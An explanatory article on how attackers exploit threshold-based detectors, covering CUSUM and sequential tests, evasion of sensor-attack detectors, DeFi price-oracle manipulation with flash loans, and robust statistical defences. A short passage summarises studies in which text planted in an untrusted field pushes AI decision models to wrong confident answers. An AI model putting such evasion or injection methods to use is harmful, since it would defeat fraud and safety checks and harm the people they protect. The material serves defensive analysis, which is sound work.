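# How adversarial evidence exploits threshold-based decision systems: spikes, oscillation and stale data

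## How threshold-based decisions work and how evidence can mislead them

A threshold-based decision system reduces evidence to a numerical score and changes its conclusion or acts when the score reaches a fixed threshold. Payment companies screen card purchases this way, and engineers have designed threshold-based detectors for tampered electricity meters and cars that send false hazard reports. Statisticians have known since the 1940s how to set the threshold so that errors stay rare, but their guarantees assume that nobody is choosing the evidence to move the score. Adversarial evidence is evidence that someone supplies or times for that purpose.

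The payment company Stripe runs such a check, called Radar, on payments that it handles for other businesses. Suppose a buyer pays with a card that the shop has never seen, and this counts against the payment. An AI model combines this fact with hundreds of other risk factors and data from other businesses in Stripe's network, and returns a risk score between 0 and 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or more indicates elevated risk and a score of 75 or more high risk, and Radar blocks high-risk payments by default. In Stripe's sample record of a blocked payment, the score is 92 and the charge never reaches the card network. Another sample payment scores 68; the network approves it and Radar queues it for manual review. The unfamiliar card may add only a few points, but that is enough to block a payment that would otherwise score just below 75.

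A separate rule turns the score into an action. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* gives the general form as "{action} if {attribute} {operator} {value}". A business on a suitable plan can write its own rules, for example to review every payment above 1,000 dollars made with a prepaid card. Stripe now marks its default rule for blocking high-risk payments as deprecated. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, Stripe disables that rule when a business first turns on one of the newer risk settings, and specialised models with their own thresholds take over.

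Radar raises a false alarm when it blocks an honest buyer and makes a missed detection when it lets a fraudulent payment through. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, observe that designers often have to trade one error against the other, depending on which they can better tolerate. They do this by adjusting the threshold, since a low threshold produces frequent false alarms and a high one lets attacks pass.

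Evidence also arrives in batches, which are groups of items that the system processes in one update. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) proposes a power-grid detector in which each meter takes several measurements between updates and the detector evaluates them together. Taking more measurements per interval protects better against noise, so large batches are useful as long as the errors in them are accidental.

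### Three kinds of rule

Radar's block at a score of 75 is a one-shot gate. It compares each payment's score with the threshold, acts, and keeps nothing for the next comparison. Control engineers call such a rule "static", and *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais, 2019) calls it "stateless".

An accumulating test compares a running total or average of past evidence with the threshold. Ten slightly odd payments can together trip an accumulating test even if none of them would trip a gate. Murguia and Ruths see its main advantage as detecting weak but persistent attacks.

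Other rules set a state that lasts until something changes it. When a shop refunds a payment and marks it as fraudulent, Stripe adds the email address and the card to block lists. A shop can also put a customer on an allow list, and Radar will then not block that customer's payment method or email address. Similarly, the fraud models score only the first payment of a recurring Stripe Billing subscription, although Radar still evaluates its rules for every later payment. Many systems combine these kinds of rule. For example, a platform can tell Stripe to pause payouts to any account with a high dispute rate, which builds up over many payments.

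### The likelihood ratio and Wald's sequential test

A test that accumulates evidence needs a common unit of weight, usually the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. For example, suppose a hypothetical monitor records whether each payment from a single account passes or fails a security-code check, and that 10% of payments fail on an honest account and 40% on a hijacked one. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.1 = 4 in favour of hijacking, and a pass has a ratio of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, which is mild evidence of honesty. For independent observations the ratios multiply, so their natural logarithms add, with each failure contributing +1.39 and each pass −0.41.

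In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald built a test on this product, with no sample size set in advance. After each observation, the test compares the accumulated likelihood ratio with two boundaries. It stops with the verdict "hijacked" if the ratio is at or above the upper boundary, and "honest" if it is at or below the lower one. Otherwise, it takes another observation. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) writes the same test as a running sum of log-likelihood ratios between a negative and a positive threshold. It also restates the result that made the test famous. If the observations are independent and identically distributed, no test with error probabilities as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

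Wald proposed an upper boundary of (1−β)/α and a lower boundary of β/(1−α), where α is the tolerated probability of a false alarm and β that of a missed detection. Common software packages still use these values. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) points out that they keep the sum of the two error probabilities within α+β but do not hold each error to its own limit. Wald assumed that the ratio lands exactly on a boundary, but each piece of evidence moves it by a discrete step, so it usually jumps past. The slightly wider boundaries 1/α and β guarantee both limits. With α and β at 5%, these are 20 and 0.05. In the invented example, two failures bring the ratio to 16, which is not enough for a decision, and a third takes it to 64, well above the upper boundary. Eight passes in a row from the start would instead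 bring it down to 0.039, below the lower boundary, and clear the account.

On an honest account, 10% of payments fail, each multiplying the ratio by 4, and 90% succeed, each multiplying it by 2/3. The average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the ratio is not expected to rise or fall. Fischer and Ramdas apply Ville's inequality, which states that such a process, if it starts at 1 and is never negative, has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. An honest account therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the upper boundary of 20, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee depends on the 10% and 90% being correct. It no longer holds if a person decides which payments fail, because they can multiply the ratio by 4 every time.

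### CUSUM and the average weight of evidence

Wald's test answers one question and stops. A monitor for hijacked accounts has a different task, because an account may be honest for years and change hands on an unknown day. A plain running sum would serve badly here. Honest payments lower the sum by 0.23 on average, so a hundred of them leave a balance of about −23, and a hijacker could draw on that credit for a long time before the sum rose above zero. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954, removes the credit by never allowing the total to fall below zero:

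g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio of observation t), starting from g(0) = 0.

It raises an alarm when g reaches a threshold h. With h = 3, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20, five payments might go as follows (figures rounded).

| Payment | Security check | Log-likelihood ratio | Total g(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | −0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | fail | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | pass | −0.41 | 0.98 |
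| 4 | fail | +1.39 | 2.37 |
| 5 | fail | +1.39 | 3.75, alarm |

The first payment would have taken the total to −0.41, but the floor keeps it at zero. The third payment lowers the total but leaves it above zero, and the fifth takes it over the threshold.

Because the floor keeps restarting CUSUM, it will sooner or later raise a false alarm on any honest account, if only because three payments happen to fail in a row. Designers therefore fix the average time between false alarms instead of the probability of ever raising one. Kurt and colleagues note that if the distributions before and after the change are known, CUSUM is optimal in the sense that it has the smallest worst-case average detection delay for a given average time between false alarms.

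The total climbs faster when the two hypotheses differ more. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this difference as the average log-likelihood ratio per observation. If f1 is the distribution of observations on a hijacked account and f0 is the distribution on an honest one, then KL(f1, f0) is the sum, over all possible observations x, of f1(x) × log(f1(x)/f0(x)). In the example it equals 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.31. Each payment on a hijacked account adds that much on average, so the total takes about ten payments to reach a threshold of 3. The divergence is not symmetric. KL(f0, f1), about 0.23 here, is the average amount that an honest payment subtracts before the floor is applied.

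All of this assumes that f1 is known, but an attacker may not behave as any model predicts. Murguia and Ruths raise this objection to likelihood ratios in security. Their version of CUSUM sums a measure of how far each sensor reading lies from its predicted value, minus a fixed allowance for ordinary noise. The floor and the threshold are unchanged.

### What the attacker controls

Security researchers use a threat model to set out in advance what an attacker can and cannot do. In the threat model that fits threshold systems, the attacker controls some of the evidence but cannot change the decision rule. *S1-Evo* (2026), a study of attacks on AI models that choose one answer from a fixed list, uses a strict version. Its attacker can only add misleading text before or after the contents of one untrusted field, such as a support ticket or a note, and cannot alter the rules, the list of answers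 or any trusted field. If the system carries out only answers above a set confidence, the wrong answer must also exceed that level. Sensor attacks follow the same pattern in hardware, with the attacker replacing readings on their way to the controller. Chamanbaz and colleagues further assume that the attacker can tamper with either the sensor readings or the control commands, but not both at once, because an attacker who could do both and had a model of the plant could make the two agree and avoid detection.

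When a system computes its threshold from incoming data, attackers can change the threshold as well as the evidence. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) tested such a threshold in a network of vehicles that score one another's trustworthiness. When there were many attackers, they lowered the median trust score and widened the spread of scores until the threshold fell below their own scores. In the worst condition, F1, a measure of detection quality between 0 and 1, was 0.077, compared with 0.716 for a fixed threshold.

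It is prudent to assume that the attacker knows the threshold, since Stripe, for example, publishes its default. The current score is harder to learn. Kurt and colleagues argue that to compute it for the full power-grid detector, an attacker would have to watch every measurement in the network at all times, which they consider infeasible in practice. An attacker who knows the system and the detector's settings could still rehearse offline on a simulation, but because the measurements are noisy, they could steer the score only on average.

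An attacker may want either kind of error. A card thief wants a missed detection, as does the attacker in most of the control literature. Murguia and Ruths, for example, analyse "zero-alarm" attacks, which never trigger the detector. Someone who wants a competitor's customers turned away wants false alarms. Some attackers also gain just by making the system uncertain. *JevBreak* (2026) found that failed attacks on AI decision models still pushed many answers below the confidence threshold, enough to flood the human review queue.

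### The assumption behind each attack

A spike attack is a short burst of strong or numerous evidence that carries the score over the threshold. It exploits the assumption that a single batch will not cross the threshold by accident. On the invented account, three failed checks in one batch lift the CUSUM total from 0 to 4.16 in a single update. The threshold of 3 is reasonable because an honest account produces three failures in three payments only once in a thousand times, but anyone who enters three wrong codes on purpose will produce them every time. Clipping, which caps the weight of any single observation, reduces the effect. Control engineers would call such a burst "false data injection", a term that covers any planted reading.

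CUSUM is also "mainly designed for detecting persistent changes", as Kurt and colleagues put it, so an attacker can exploit it by alternating harmful and harmless behaviour. This is an on-off attack. Kurt and colleagues also call such attacks "non-persistent" or "intermittent", and *IPEK* (2026), a study of trust between vehicles, labels the pattern "OnOff". After the fourth payment in the table, the total is 2.37. If the hijacker then makes six payments that pass, the total returns to zero and the monitor retains no trace of the two failures. Against a rule that holds a state, alternation can instead move the score back and forth across the threshold, so that the system keeps changing its conclusion. This is called forced switching, and engineers counter it with hysteresis, which sets a higher threshold for entering a state than for leaving it.

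Finally, all these rules use evidence as if it were current. Stale evidence was valid when recorded but no longer is. In a replay attack, an intruder feeds the controller old readings from normal operation, so the score stays low. Rules that hold a state are vulnerable even if nobody replays old data. For example, the score of a subscription's first payment does not show who is using the card a year later. A thief who takes over an email address on a shop's allow list also gains its exemption from blocking, even though the shop had good reason to grant it.

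## Spikes: one burst of evidence that crosses the threshold

Suppose a traffic service marks a road as closed when the probability of a blockage exceeds 95%. Before any reports, the probability is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Ten cars then report a blockage in the same batch, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a blockage. If the service treats the reports as independent, it multiplies the ten ratios and gets 3^10 = 59,049. The odds rise to 59,049 to 99, which is a probability of 99.8%. Seven reports would have been enough for the service to mark the road as closed.

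Now suppose one car sent the report and the other nine copied it. The batch then contains a single observation with a ratio of 3, so the odds are 3 to 99 and the probability is only 2.9%. The ten messages look the same either way, so the service cannot tell from them alone which figure is right. Clipping would not help, because no single report carries much weight.

Even a small chance that the reports are copies should greatly reduce the estimated probability of a blockage. Suppose a car has a 90% chance of sending the report if there is a blockage and a 30% chance if there is none, and that there is a 1% chance, whatever the state of the road, that all ten reports come from one source. On a clear road, ten independent cars would all send a false report about six times in a million. Copies of a single false report would produce the same batch about three times in a thousand, so copying explains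 nearly all false batches. Allowing for copying reduces the likelihood ratio for the whole batch from 59,049 to about 118, and the probability of a blockage to 54%. If the chance of copying is 10%, the probability is 12%. An attacker sends copies specifically when the road is clear, which would justify an even lower probability.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes this attack in networks of computers that report market prices to blockchains. An attacker who runs many apparently independent computers gives a false price more weight.

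### Surge, bias and geometric attacks

An attacker who wants to avoid an alarm can also use a burst of false evidence. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor whose sensors report to an automatic controller. The reactor normally runs at a pressure of 2,700 kilopascals (kPa) and may explode above 3,000 kPa. Their attacker falsifies sensor readings so that the controller lets the pressure rise, but must keep a CUSUM detector's running total below its alarm threshold. They assumed the attacker knows the threshold and all the detector's other settings.

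Like the CUSUM of Murguia and Ruths, the one used by Cárdenas and colleagues adds up the gaps between readings and predictions, after subtracting a fixed allowance from each. Its predictions come from a mathematical model of the reactor. For the pressure sensor, they chose an allowance of 4.1 and a threshold of 10,000. In their simulations, raising the threshold made false alarms exponentially rarer but lengthened detection times only linearly. They could use a high threshold because the reactor responds slowly. Even with no detector to evade, an attacker who reported the lowest possible pressure needed about 20 hours to make the reactor unsafe.

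The false readings can differ from the predictions by a total of 10,000, beyond the allowance, before the alarm goes off. In a surge attack, the attacker sends the most extreme reading available until the total reaches this threshold, then keeps the total there. If each reading were 1,000 kPa too low, the extreme phase would last ten updates. After that, the attacker could sustain an error of only 4.1 kPa. Surge attacks did no significant damage because the reactor had only begun to respond when the extreme phase ended, and the small errors still possible had no effect.

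A bias attack adds the same error to every reading, and that error has to be smaller the longer the attack must go undetected. An attacker who wants to escape detection for n updates can add at most 10,000/n + 4.1 kPa to each reading, which is 14.1 kPa over 1,000 updates and 5.1 kPa over 10,000.

A geometric attack starts with tiny errors and multiplies them by a constant factor at each update, so most of the error it can add undetected falls in the last few readings. By then, the early errors have moved the reactor towards a more vulnerable state. This was the most successful strategy, and the detector missed it, but at the chosen thresholds the undetected attacks did not make the reactor unsafe. Cárdenas and colleagues attribute much of this to the plant's resilient design and warn that many large control systems lack it.

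The surge failed because the reactor was slow, but a lending program on a blockchain can read a price and pay out a loan within a single transaction.

### How a trading pool sets its price

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that a network of computers extends one block at a time. Smart contracts are programs on the blockchain that hold and move money under fixed rules. *SoK* (Werner, Perez et al., 2021) surveys the financial services built from smart contracts, known as decentralised finance, or DeFi. One such service is the trading pool, which holds reserves of two assets. Customers trade against these reserves instead of with one another.

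The most common pricing rule keeps the product of the two reserves constant (x × y = k). Xiong and colleagues simulated a pool with 100 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 200,000 USDC, a token worth about one dollar. The price of 1 ETH is the ratio of the reserves, 200,000/100 = 2,000 USDC, and k is 20 million. If a trader sells 50 ETH to the pool, the pool then holds 150 ETH, and the rule requires it to keep 20,000,000/150 = 133,333 USDC. The trader receives the remaining 66,667 USDC, and the price falls 55.56% to 133,333/150 = 888.89 USDC.

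A sale that increases the ETH reserve by a fraction f divides the price by (1 + f)². Here f is 0.5, so the sale divides the price by 2.25. In a pool ten times as deep, the same sale would lower the price by only 9.3%, so shallow pools are the easiest to distort.

Distorting a pool is normally expensive. In this example the seller received an average of 1,333 USDC for each ETH, although the price elsewhere was 2,000. Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets, would soon buy the cheap ETH and push the price back up. A flash loan removes much of this cost. It requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same transaction or the blockchain cancels the transaction. A person with almost no money can borrow a large sum, distort a pool, use the false price elsewhere and reverse the trade before anyone else can act. Werner and colleagues point out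 that if the plan fails, the attacker loses only the transaction fee.

### From a false price to loans and forced sales

DeFi lenders usually require collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral's value falls below a set multiple of the debt, other users may pay off the debt and buy the collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. The lending contract values the collateral using an oracle, which supplies outside data such as market prices. A false price can cause harm whether it is too high or too low.

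A lending contract lends too much if the price it uses for the collateral is too high. *ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) gives the example of a contract that requires collateral worth 150% of the loan. At the true price of 400 dollars, 375 ETH is worth 150,000 dollars and supports a loan of 100,000 dollars. An attacker makes a large purchase that raises the pool's price to 1,733.33 dollars, so the same 375 ETH supports a loan of 433,333 dollars. After reversing the purchase, the attacker can abandon the collateral and keep the loan, which is about 283,000 dollars more than the collateral was worth, before fees.

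If the price is too low, the contract sells the collateral of borrowers who have done nothing wrong. For example, a borrower might pledge 10 ETH for a $10,000 loan with a liquidation threshold of 150%. At $2,000 per ETH, the collateral is worth twice the debt. At the distorted price of $888.89, the contract values the collateral at $8,889 and allows it to be liquidated, though its market value has not changed.

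Harvest, an investment service, lost 33.8 million dollars in 2020, the largest loss to this type of price attack that Werner and colleagues list for that year. Harvest valued customers' deposits at the current price in a pool of two dollar-linked tokens. In one round, the attacker used borrowed money to unbalance the pool, deposited 60.6 million tokens, restored the balance and withdrew 61.1 million, a gain of less than 1%. The attacker ran this sequence 32 times. A small price error can therefore cause a large loss when the sums are large and the attacker can exploit it repeatedly.

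Missing checks made other attacks easy. Xiong and colleagues found that the contracts of Warp Finance, a lender that lost about $7.8 million in December 2020, took the current price from a single pool, with no smoothing, no second source and no check on the pool's depth. Twindex, which lost about $3.8 million in February 2022, let anyone trigger a price update, so the attacker could trigger one while the price was false. It also accepted prices more than 50% outside the normal range.

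*Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 36 of the 200 costliest incidents in one database were flash-loan attacks, with losses of over 418 million dollars, though flash loans can also be used in other kinds of attack. *Defending the Peg* (Zeng, Ye and Li, 2026) says that false price data is still the main way to attack dollar-linked tokens backed by cryptocurrency collateral.

### The Compound liquidations of November 2020

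A false price can do as much damage even when nobody is known to have planned it. Many customers of the lending service Compound had borrowed DAI, a token designed to stay at one dollar. In November 2020, its price jumped by about 30% on two markets, Coinbase Pro and Uniswap. This increased the value of debts in DAI, and borrowers whose collateral was no longer sufficient were liquidated. Compound's founder said 124 users were affected, according to the news site Bitpush.

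The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* compares that total with Compound's 6.3 million dollars of liquidations on a day in July 2020. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) also attributes the November surge in liquidations to an irregular DAI price from Compound's oracle. The study counted 28,138 liquidations on four lending platforms up to the end of April 2021, with collateral worth 807 million dollars. If The Block's figure is right, this episode accounted for about 11% of that value.

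As a safeguard, Compound compared the price it took from Coinbase with an average price from Uniswap, allowing a difference of 20%. Both had recorded the inflated price, so the Coinbase price passed the check. Bitpush found that prices on two other exchanges, Kraken and Bitfinex, were relatively stable and would not have led to the liquidations. The check failed in much the same way as the traffic service's calculation, because it counted two prices that rose together as independent confirmation.

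Werner and colleagues class the episode as an incidental price deviation rather than a deliberate one. The contracts had no way to distinguish the two, so a deliberate deviation of the same size would have triggered the same liquidations.

The number of borrowers close to the threshold matters as much as the size of the error. *Liquidations* (2020) found that, from the beginning of July 2020, $350–600 million of collateral on Compound was within a 5% price move of liquidation. A modest spike could therefore have exposed many borrowers to liquidation at once.

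### Averaging prices over time

The usual remedy for a brief distortion is a time-weighted average. The pool keeps a cumulative price C, to which each price contributes in proportion to how long it lasted. A contract that wants the average between times t0 and t1 computes

average = (C(t1) − C(t0)) / (t1 − t0).

If an attacker distorts a price and restores it within the same transaction, the false price has no weight in a time-weighted average because it lasts no time. To affect the average, the attacker has to keep the price distorted until a later block, which rules out a flash loan and gives arbitrageurs a chance to trade against it.

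Suppose the price of 888.89 from the simulated pool lasts for one block and the contract averages over 30 blocks of equal length. If the price is 2,000 in the other 29 blocks, the average is (29 × 2,000 + 888.89)/30 = 1,962.96. The pool's price falls by 55.56%, but the price the contract uses falls by only 1.85%. In a test by Xiong and colleagues, averaging similarly kept the deviation below 5%. They ran the test on a single computer with one simplified pool and an attack of 50 ETH, so it confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence of how averaging would perform against an attacker who adapts.

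An average protects less well against a rise than against a fall. A price can't fall by more than 100%, so one block in 30 can lower the average by at most 3.3%, but a price can rise by any amount. If the attacker buys 50 ETH from the same pool instead of selling 50, the reserves become 50 ETH and 400,000 USDC, and the price rises to 8,000. One block at that price raises the 30-block average by 10%, to 2,200. The attacker has paid 200,000 USDC for ETH worth 100,000 elsewhere, and will lose much of the difference if arbitrageurs sell into the pool before the attacker can sell back. The purchase could still be worthwhile if the attacker can take enough from the lender.

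An attacker can also hold a false price for several blocks. The table shows how the 30-block average changes as the price stays at 888.89 for longer. The last column gives the median, which is the middle value when the 30 prices are sorted.

| Blocks at 888.89 | Average | Change in average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,962.96 | −1.85% | 2,000 |
| 6 | 1,777.78 | −11.11% | 2,000 |
| 16 | 1,407.41 | −29.63% | 888.89 |

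In April 2022, an attacker defeated a price average taken over a short window by manipulating the price of INV, the token of the lending service Inverse Finance, on the exchange SushiSwap. Park and colleagues consider the short window the main cause of Inverse Finance's loss. A longer window makes an attack more expensive, but the contract then takes longer to register genuine price changes.

Park and colleagues also cite research showing that manipulators can reduce the cost of attacking even a long window if they collude with miners. Miners assemble new blocks and choose which transactions to include and in what order. Werner and colleagues note that people can bribe miners to change that order. A miner who controlled several blocks in a row could leave out the arbitrageurs' trades, so the attacker wouldn't have to spend more money to maintain the false price. The usual argument for averaging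 assumes that arbitrageurs can always respond, which isn't true when the attacker can influence which trades go through.

### Medians over time and over sources

The median in the table does not move until the attacker controls more than half of the blocks, when it jumps to the false price. An average shifts a little with every false block. A median is therefore better against a short spike, though it gives no gradual warning of a long one.

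The median's main drawback on a blockchain is cost. The contract has to store all recent prices to compute a median, but needs only the cumulative price at two moments to compute a time-weighted average. Ethereum users pay for computation and storage in units of gas. Bai and colleagues put the cost of one query at around 310,000 units for a median and 100,000 for a time-weighted average.

Bai and colleagues' own method, Ormer, estimates the median without keeping the full list of prices. They tested it on 4.13 million prices from trading pools, recorded between January 2022 and September 2023. Compared with a time-weighted average, it reduced the mean price error by 15.3% and the delay by 49.3%, and its cheapest version used 15.2% less gas. On a measure of resistance to manipulation that they also designed, the version with reduced delay performed 90% as well as a true median. They assume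 a limit on how many prices in the window an attacker can falsify.

A contract can also take the median of prices from several sources at the same moment. If three exchanges report 2,000, 2,001 and 888.89, the median is 2,000, while the mean is 1,630. Chainlink, the leading network of price reporters, uses medians of medians. If the sources are independent, an attacker has to control a majority of them to move such a price. An attacker who runs most of the reporting computers under different names already has that majority.

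The Compound case shows how much the result depends on the choice of sources. A median over Coinbase, Uniswap, Kraken and Bitfinex would have included two inflated prices and two stable ones. The median of an even number of values is usually the midpoint of the middle two, so it would have been about 15% too high if the price jumped 30% on both inflated markets. Adding a fifth market with a stable price would have kept the median at a stable price.

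Independent price sources are also scarce for minor coins, where contracts need them most because these coins often trade in shallow pools that are cheap to distort. Park and colleagues observe that Chainlink's reporters have little incentive to cover minor coins and that INV had no Chainlink price in April 2022.

Park and colleagues propose that each source supply a range of plausible prices instead of a single price. If an attacker may control up to β of K sources, their method keeps only the prices that lie within the ranges of at least K − β sources. With three sources and one possible attacker, for example, a price must lie within at least two of the ranges. When the sources disagree too much, no price qualifies and the method returns an empty set, as it did when they ran it on the INV data from the time of the attack. A median would have returned a number with no indication that anything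 was wrong. However, an empty set gives the lender no price to use, so the contract needs a rule for that case.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker suspends a price feed or a contract when the price moves too far from a reference. In the simulation by Xiong and colleagues, the breaker trips when the pool's price differs from the time-weighted average by more than 10%. The fall to 888.89 tripped it, so no loan or liquidation could use that price. An automatic stop is valuable because people may be unable to step in. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Vault as a credit instrument* that DeFi lenders often impose a waiting period on changes to their settings, which prevents operators from intervening when a crisis hits.

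A breaker does not stop errors smaller than its limit. A round of the Harvest attack gained less than 1%, which suggests that a 10% limit would not have stopped it. On Compound in 2020, a 5% price move would have exposed hundreds of millions of dollars in collateral to liquidation. A tighter limit would catch more of these errors but would also trip more often in ordinary trading.

The breaker also lets an attacker stop the service by tripping it deliberately. In the simulated pool, selling about 5.5 ETH, worth some 11,000 dollars, would lower the price by just over 10%, enough to trip the breaker. The attack would cost that sum, or less after buying the ETH back. Park and colleagues raise a related objection to uncertainty measures that a few false prices can inflate, because an attacker could use the resulting false alarms to deny service to everyone. A genuine crash also trips the breaker,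 just when lenders most need to sell collateral that is losing value.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system can do while it waits. When the reactor's detector raised an alarm, the controller switched from the suspect sensor to the values the model predicted. Cárdenas and colleagues cut the thresholds by a factor of ten to provoke false alarms, and the pressure still never exceeded 2,794 kPa, compared with a maximum of 2,757 kPa in normal operation. They regard the switch as a temporary measure until a human operator takes over, and estimate that the operator would have a couple of hours to do so. A lending contract has no physical model that predicts the next price, so after an alarm it must either stop or continue with an older price.

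## Statistical tests that limit the weight of any one observation

A median prevents one false price from moving a price feed. Wald's test and CUSUM lack this protection. They use each observation's full likelihood ratio, which has no upper limit for many kinds of measurement, so one extreme observation can decide the outcome. Ordinary significance tests are vulnerable in another way, because their error guarantees hold only if the sample size is fixed in advance. A person who can choose when to stop can wait for a chance peak without falsifying any data.

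### Stopping at a chance peak

Suppose a monitor checks whether a sensor's average reading has drifted from zero, using a standard test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once. If the monitor repeats the test after each of ten equal batches, using all the readings so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If it keeps testing indefinitely, it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

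*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee may fail once testing depends on what earlier rounds showed. Statisticians call this the problem of optional stopping. An attacker can exploit it wherever outsiders decide when a system evaluates its evidence, as they could with Twindex, which let anyone trigger a price update.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

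An e-process is a measure of evidence that anyone may check at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. It tests a null hypothesis, usually that nothing is wrong. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the standard definition. An e-process is a sequence of non-negative numbers E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, each computed from the data so far. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of E at the moment of stopping is at most 1, for any stopping rule that uses only the data observed up to that moment.

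Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, applies to every e-process, including the running likelihood ratio in Wald's test. If the null hypothesis is true, then

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose a person stops as soon as E reaches 1/α, which happens with probability p. The expected value of E at stopping is at least p × 1/α. It cannot exceed 1, so p is at most α. An attacker gains nothing by waiting for a peak, because the bound already applies to the highest value E ever reaches.

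E can also represent the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair if that hypothesis is true. In the invented payment example, this wealth is the running likelihood ratio. If an account is honest, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, so reaching 100 is strong evidence against honesty.

The gambler can reinvest the winnings from one round in the next, so evidence from successive rounds multiplies. The gambler may also change the bet between rounds, as long as the new bet depends only on past data.

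Such a test can reject the null hypothesis but never accept it. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) contrasts this with Wald's test, which can stop and accept either hypothesis. The gambler's money also shrinks during a long honest period, so the test takes longer to reject the null after a later hijacking. CUSUM avoids this extra delay by not letting its statistic fall below a floor.

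As with Wald's test, forged failures defeat this guarantee. Four of them multiply the gambler's wealth by 256.

### Huber's clipped likelihood ratio

The danger is greater when an observation can take any value. Suppose a working sensor's readings follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a faulty sensor's readings follow N(1,1), the same curve with mean 1. The likelihood ratio of a reading x in favour of a fault is e^(x − 1/2). A reading of 1 has a ratio of 1.65, but a reading of 10 has a ratio of about 13,360, which is enough on its own to pass a threshold of 100.

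A reading of 10 is still poor evidence of this fault. It lies nine standard deviations from the faulty sensor's mean, so a faulty sensor would almost never produce it. The likelihood ratio is enormous only because a working sensor is even less likely to produce it. Tampering would explain the reading far better, but the test compares only the two hypotheses its designer supplied.

Extreme readings can also hide a fault. A reading of −10 divides the accumulated ratio by about 36,000, and it would take 21 typical readings from a faulty sensor to restore the ratio.

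In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a test that clips each likelihood ratio between two constants:

clipped ratio = max(c′, min(c″, original ratio)).

With an illustrative cap of c″ = 3, a reading of 10 counts no more than a reading of 1.6. Four such readings bring the product to 81 and a fifth brings it to 243, so an attacker needs five to pass 100. With a floor of c′ = 1/3, a reading of −10 divides the product by only 3.

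Huber derived the constants from a contamination level, ε, which is the fraction of observations that may come from anywhere. He looked for two distributions, one close to each hypothesis, that are as hard as possible to tell apart. Their likelihood ratio is exactly the clipped ratio. If P₀ and P₁ are the original distributions and L is their likelihood ratio, the cap solves

(1 − ε) × [P₀(L < c″) + P₁(L ≥ c″)/c″] = 1,

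and a matching equation gives the floor. In the sensor example the floor is always 1/c″, and a cap of 3 corresponds to contamination of about 3.5%.

Huber proved that, with suitable stopping boundaries, this test gives the best trade-off between worst-case false alarms and worst-case missed detections. But Saha and Ramdas point out that he did not show how to set the boundaries to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level.

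### A clipped test that allows continuous checking

Saha and Ramdas turned Huber's clipped ratio into an e-process. They measure contamination by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Under the null hypothesis, the distribution of each new observation, given all earlier ones, lies within ε of P₀. The attacker may study all the past data and choose a different distortion for each observation.

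The attacker could use this freedom to make the clipped ratio larger than 1 on average. To prevent that, Saha and Ramdas divide it by a constant:

E(x) = clipped ratio of x / [m + (c″ − c′)ε],

where m is the average clipped ratio under P₀. If a quantity always lies between c′ and c″, then a distortion of size ε can change its average by at most (c″ − c′)ε. The denominator is therefore at least as large as any average the attacker can produce, so each factor E(x) has an expected value of at most 1.

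Multiplying these factors gives a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. By Ville's inequality, a system that raises an alarm when the product reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so falsely. This holds even against an attacker who adapts, because each new factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the past.

No test can work if the contamination ε is too large. A working sensor gives a reading above 0.5 about 31% of the time, and a faulty one does so about 69% of the time. The difference of 38 percentage points is the total variation distance between the two distributions. An attacker who can shift each probability by 19 points can bring both to 50%, so ε must stay below half that distance, or about 0.19 here. As ε approaches this limit, the cap falls towards 1 and the weight of each reading falls towards zero.

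Applying these formulas to the sensor example shows how much protection slows detection. The last column gives the approximate average number of readings the test needs to detect a real fault in clean data, ignoring any overshoot of the threshold of 100.

| Contamination ε | Cap c″ | Largest factor after division | Readings of 10 needed to reach 100 | Clean readings needed to detect a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
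| 0 | none | none | 1 | 9 |
| 1% | 4.85 | 4.82 | 3 | 11 |
| 3.5% | 3.00 | 2.94 | 5 | 14 |
| 10% | 1.87 | 1.80 | 8 | 24 |

Protecting against 1% contamination adds little to the detection time, but protecting against 10% more than doubles it, even without an attacker. An attacker who uses the full 10% to hide the fault could lengthen the detection time to roughly 70 readings.

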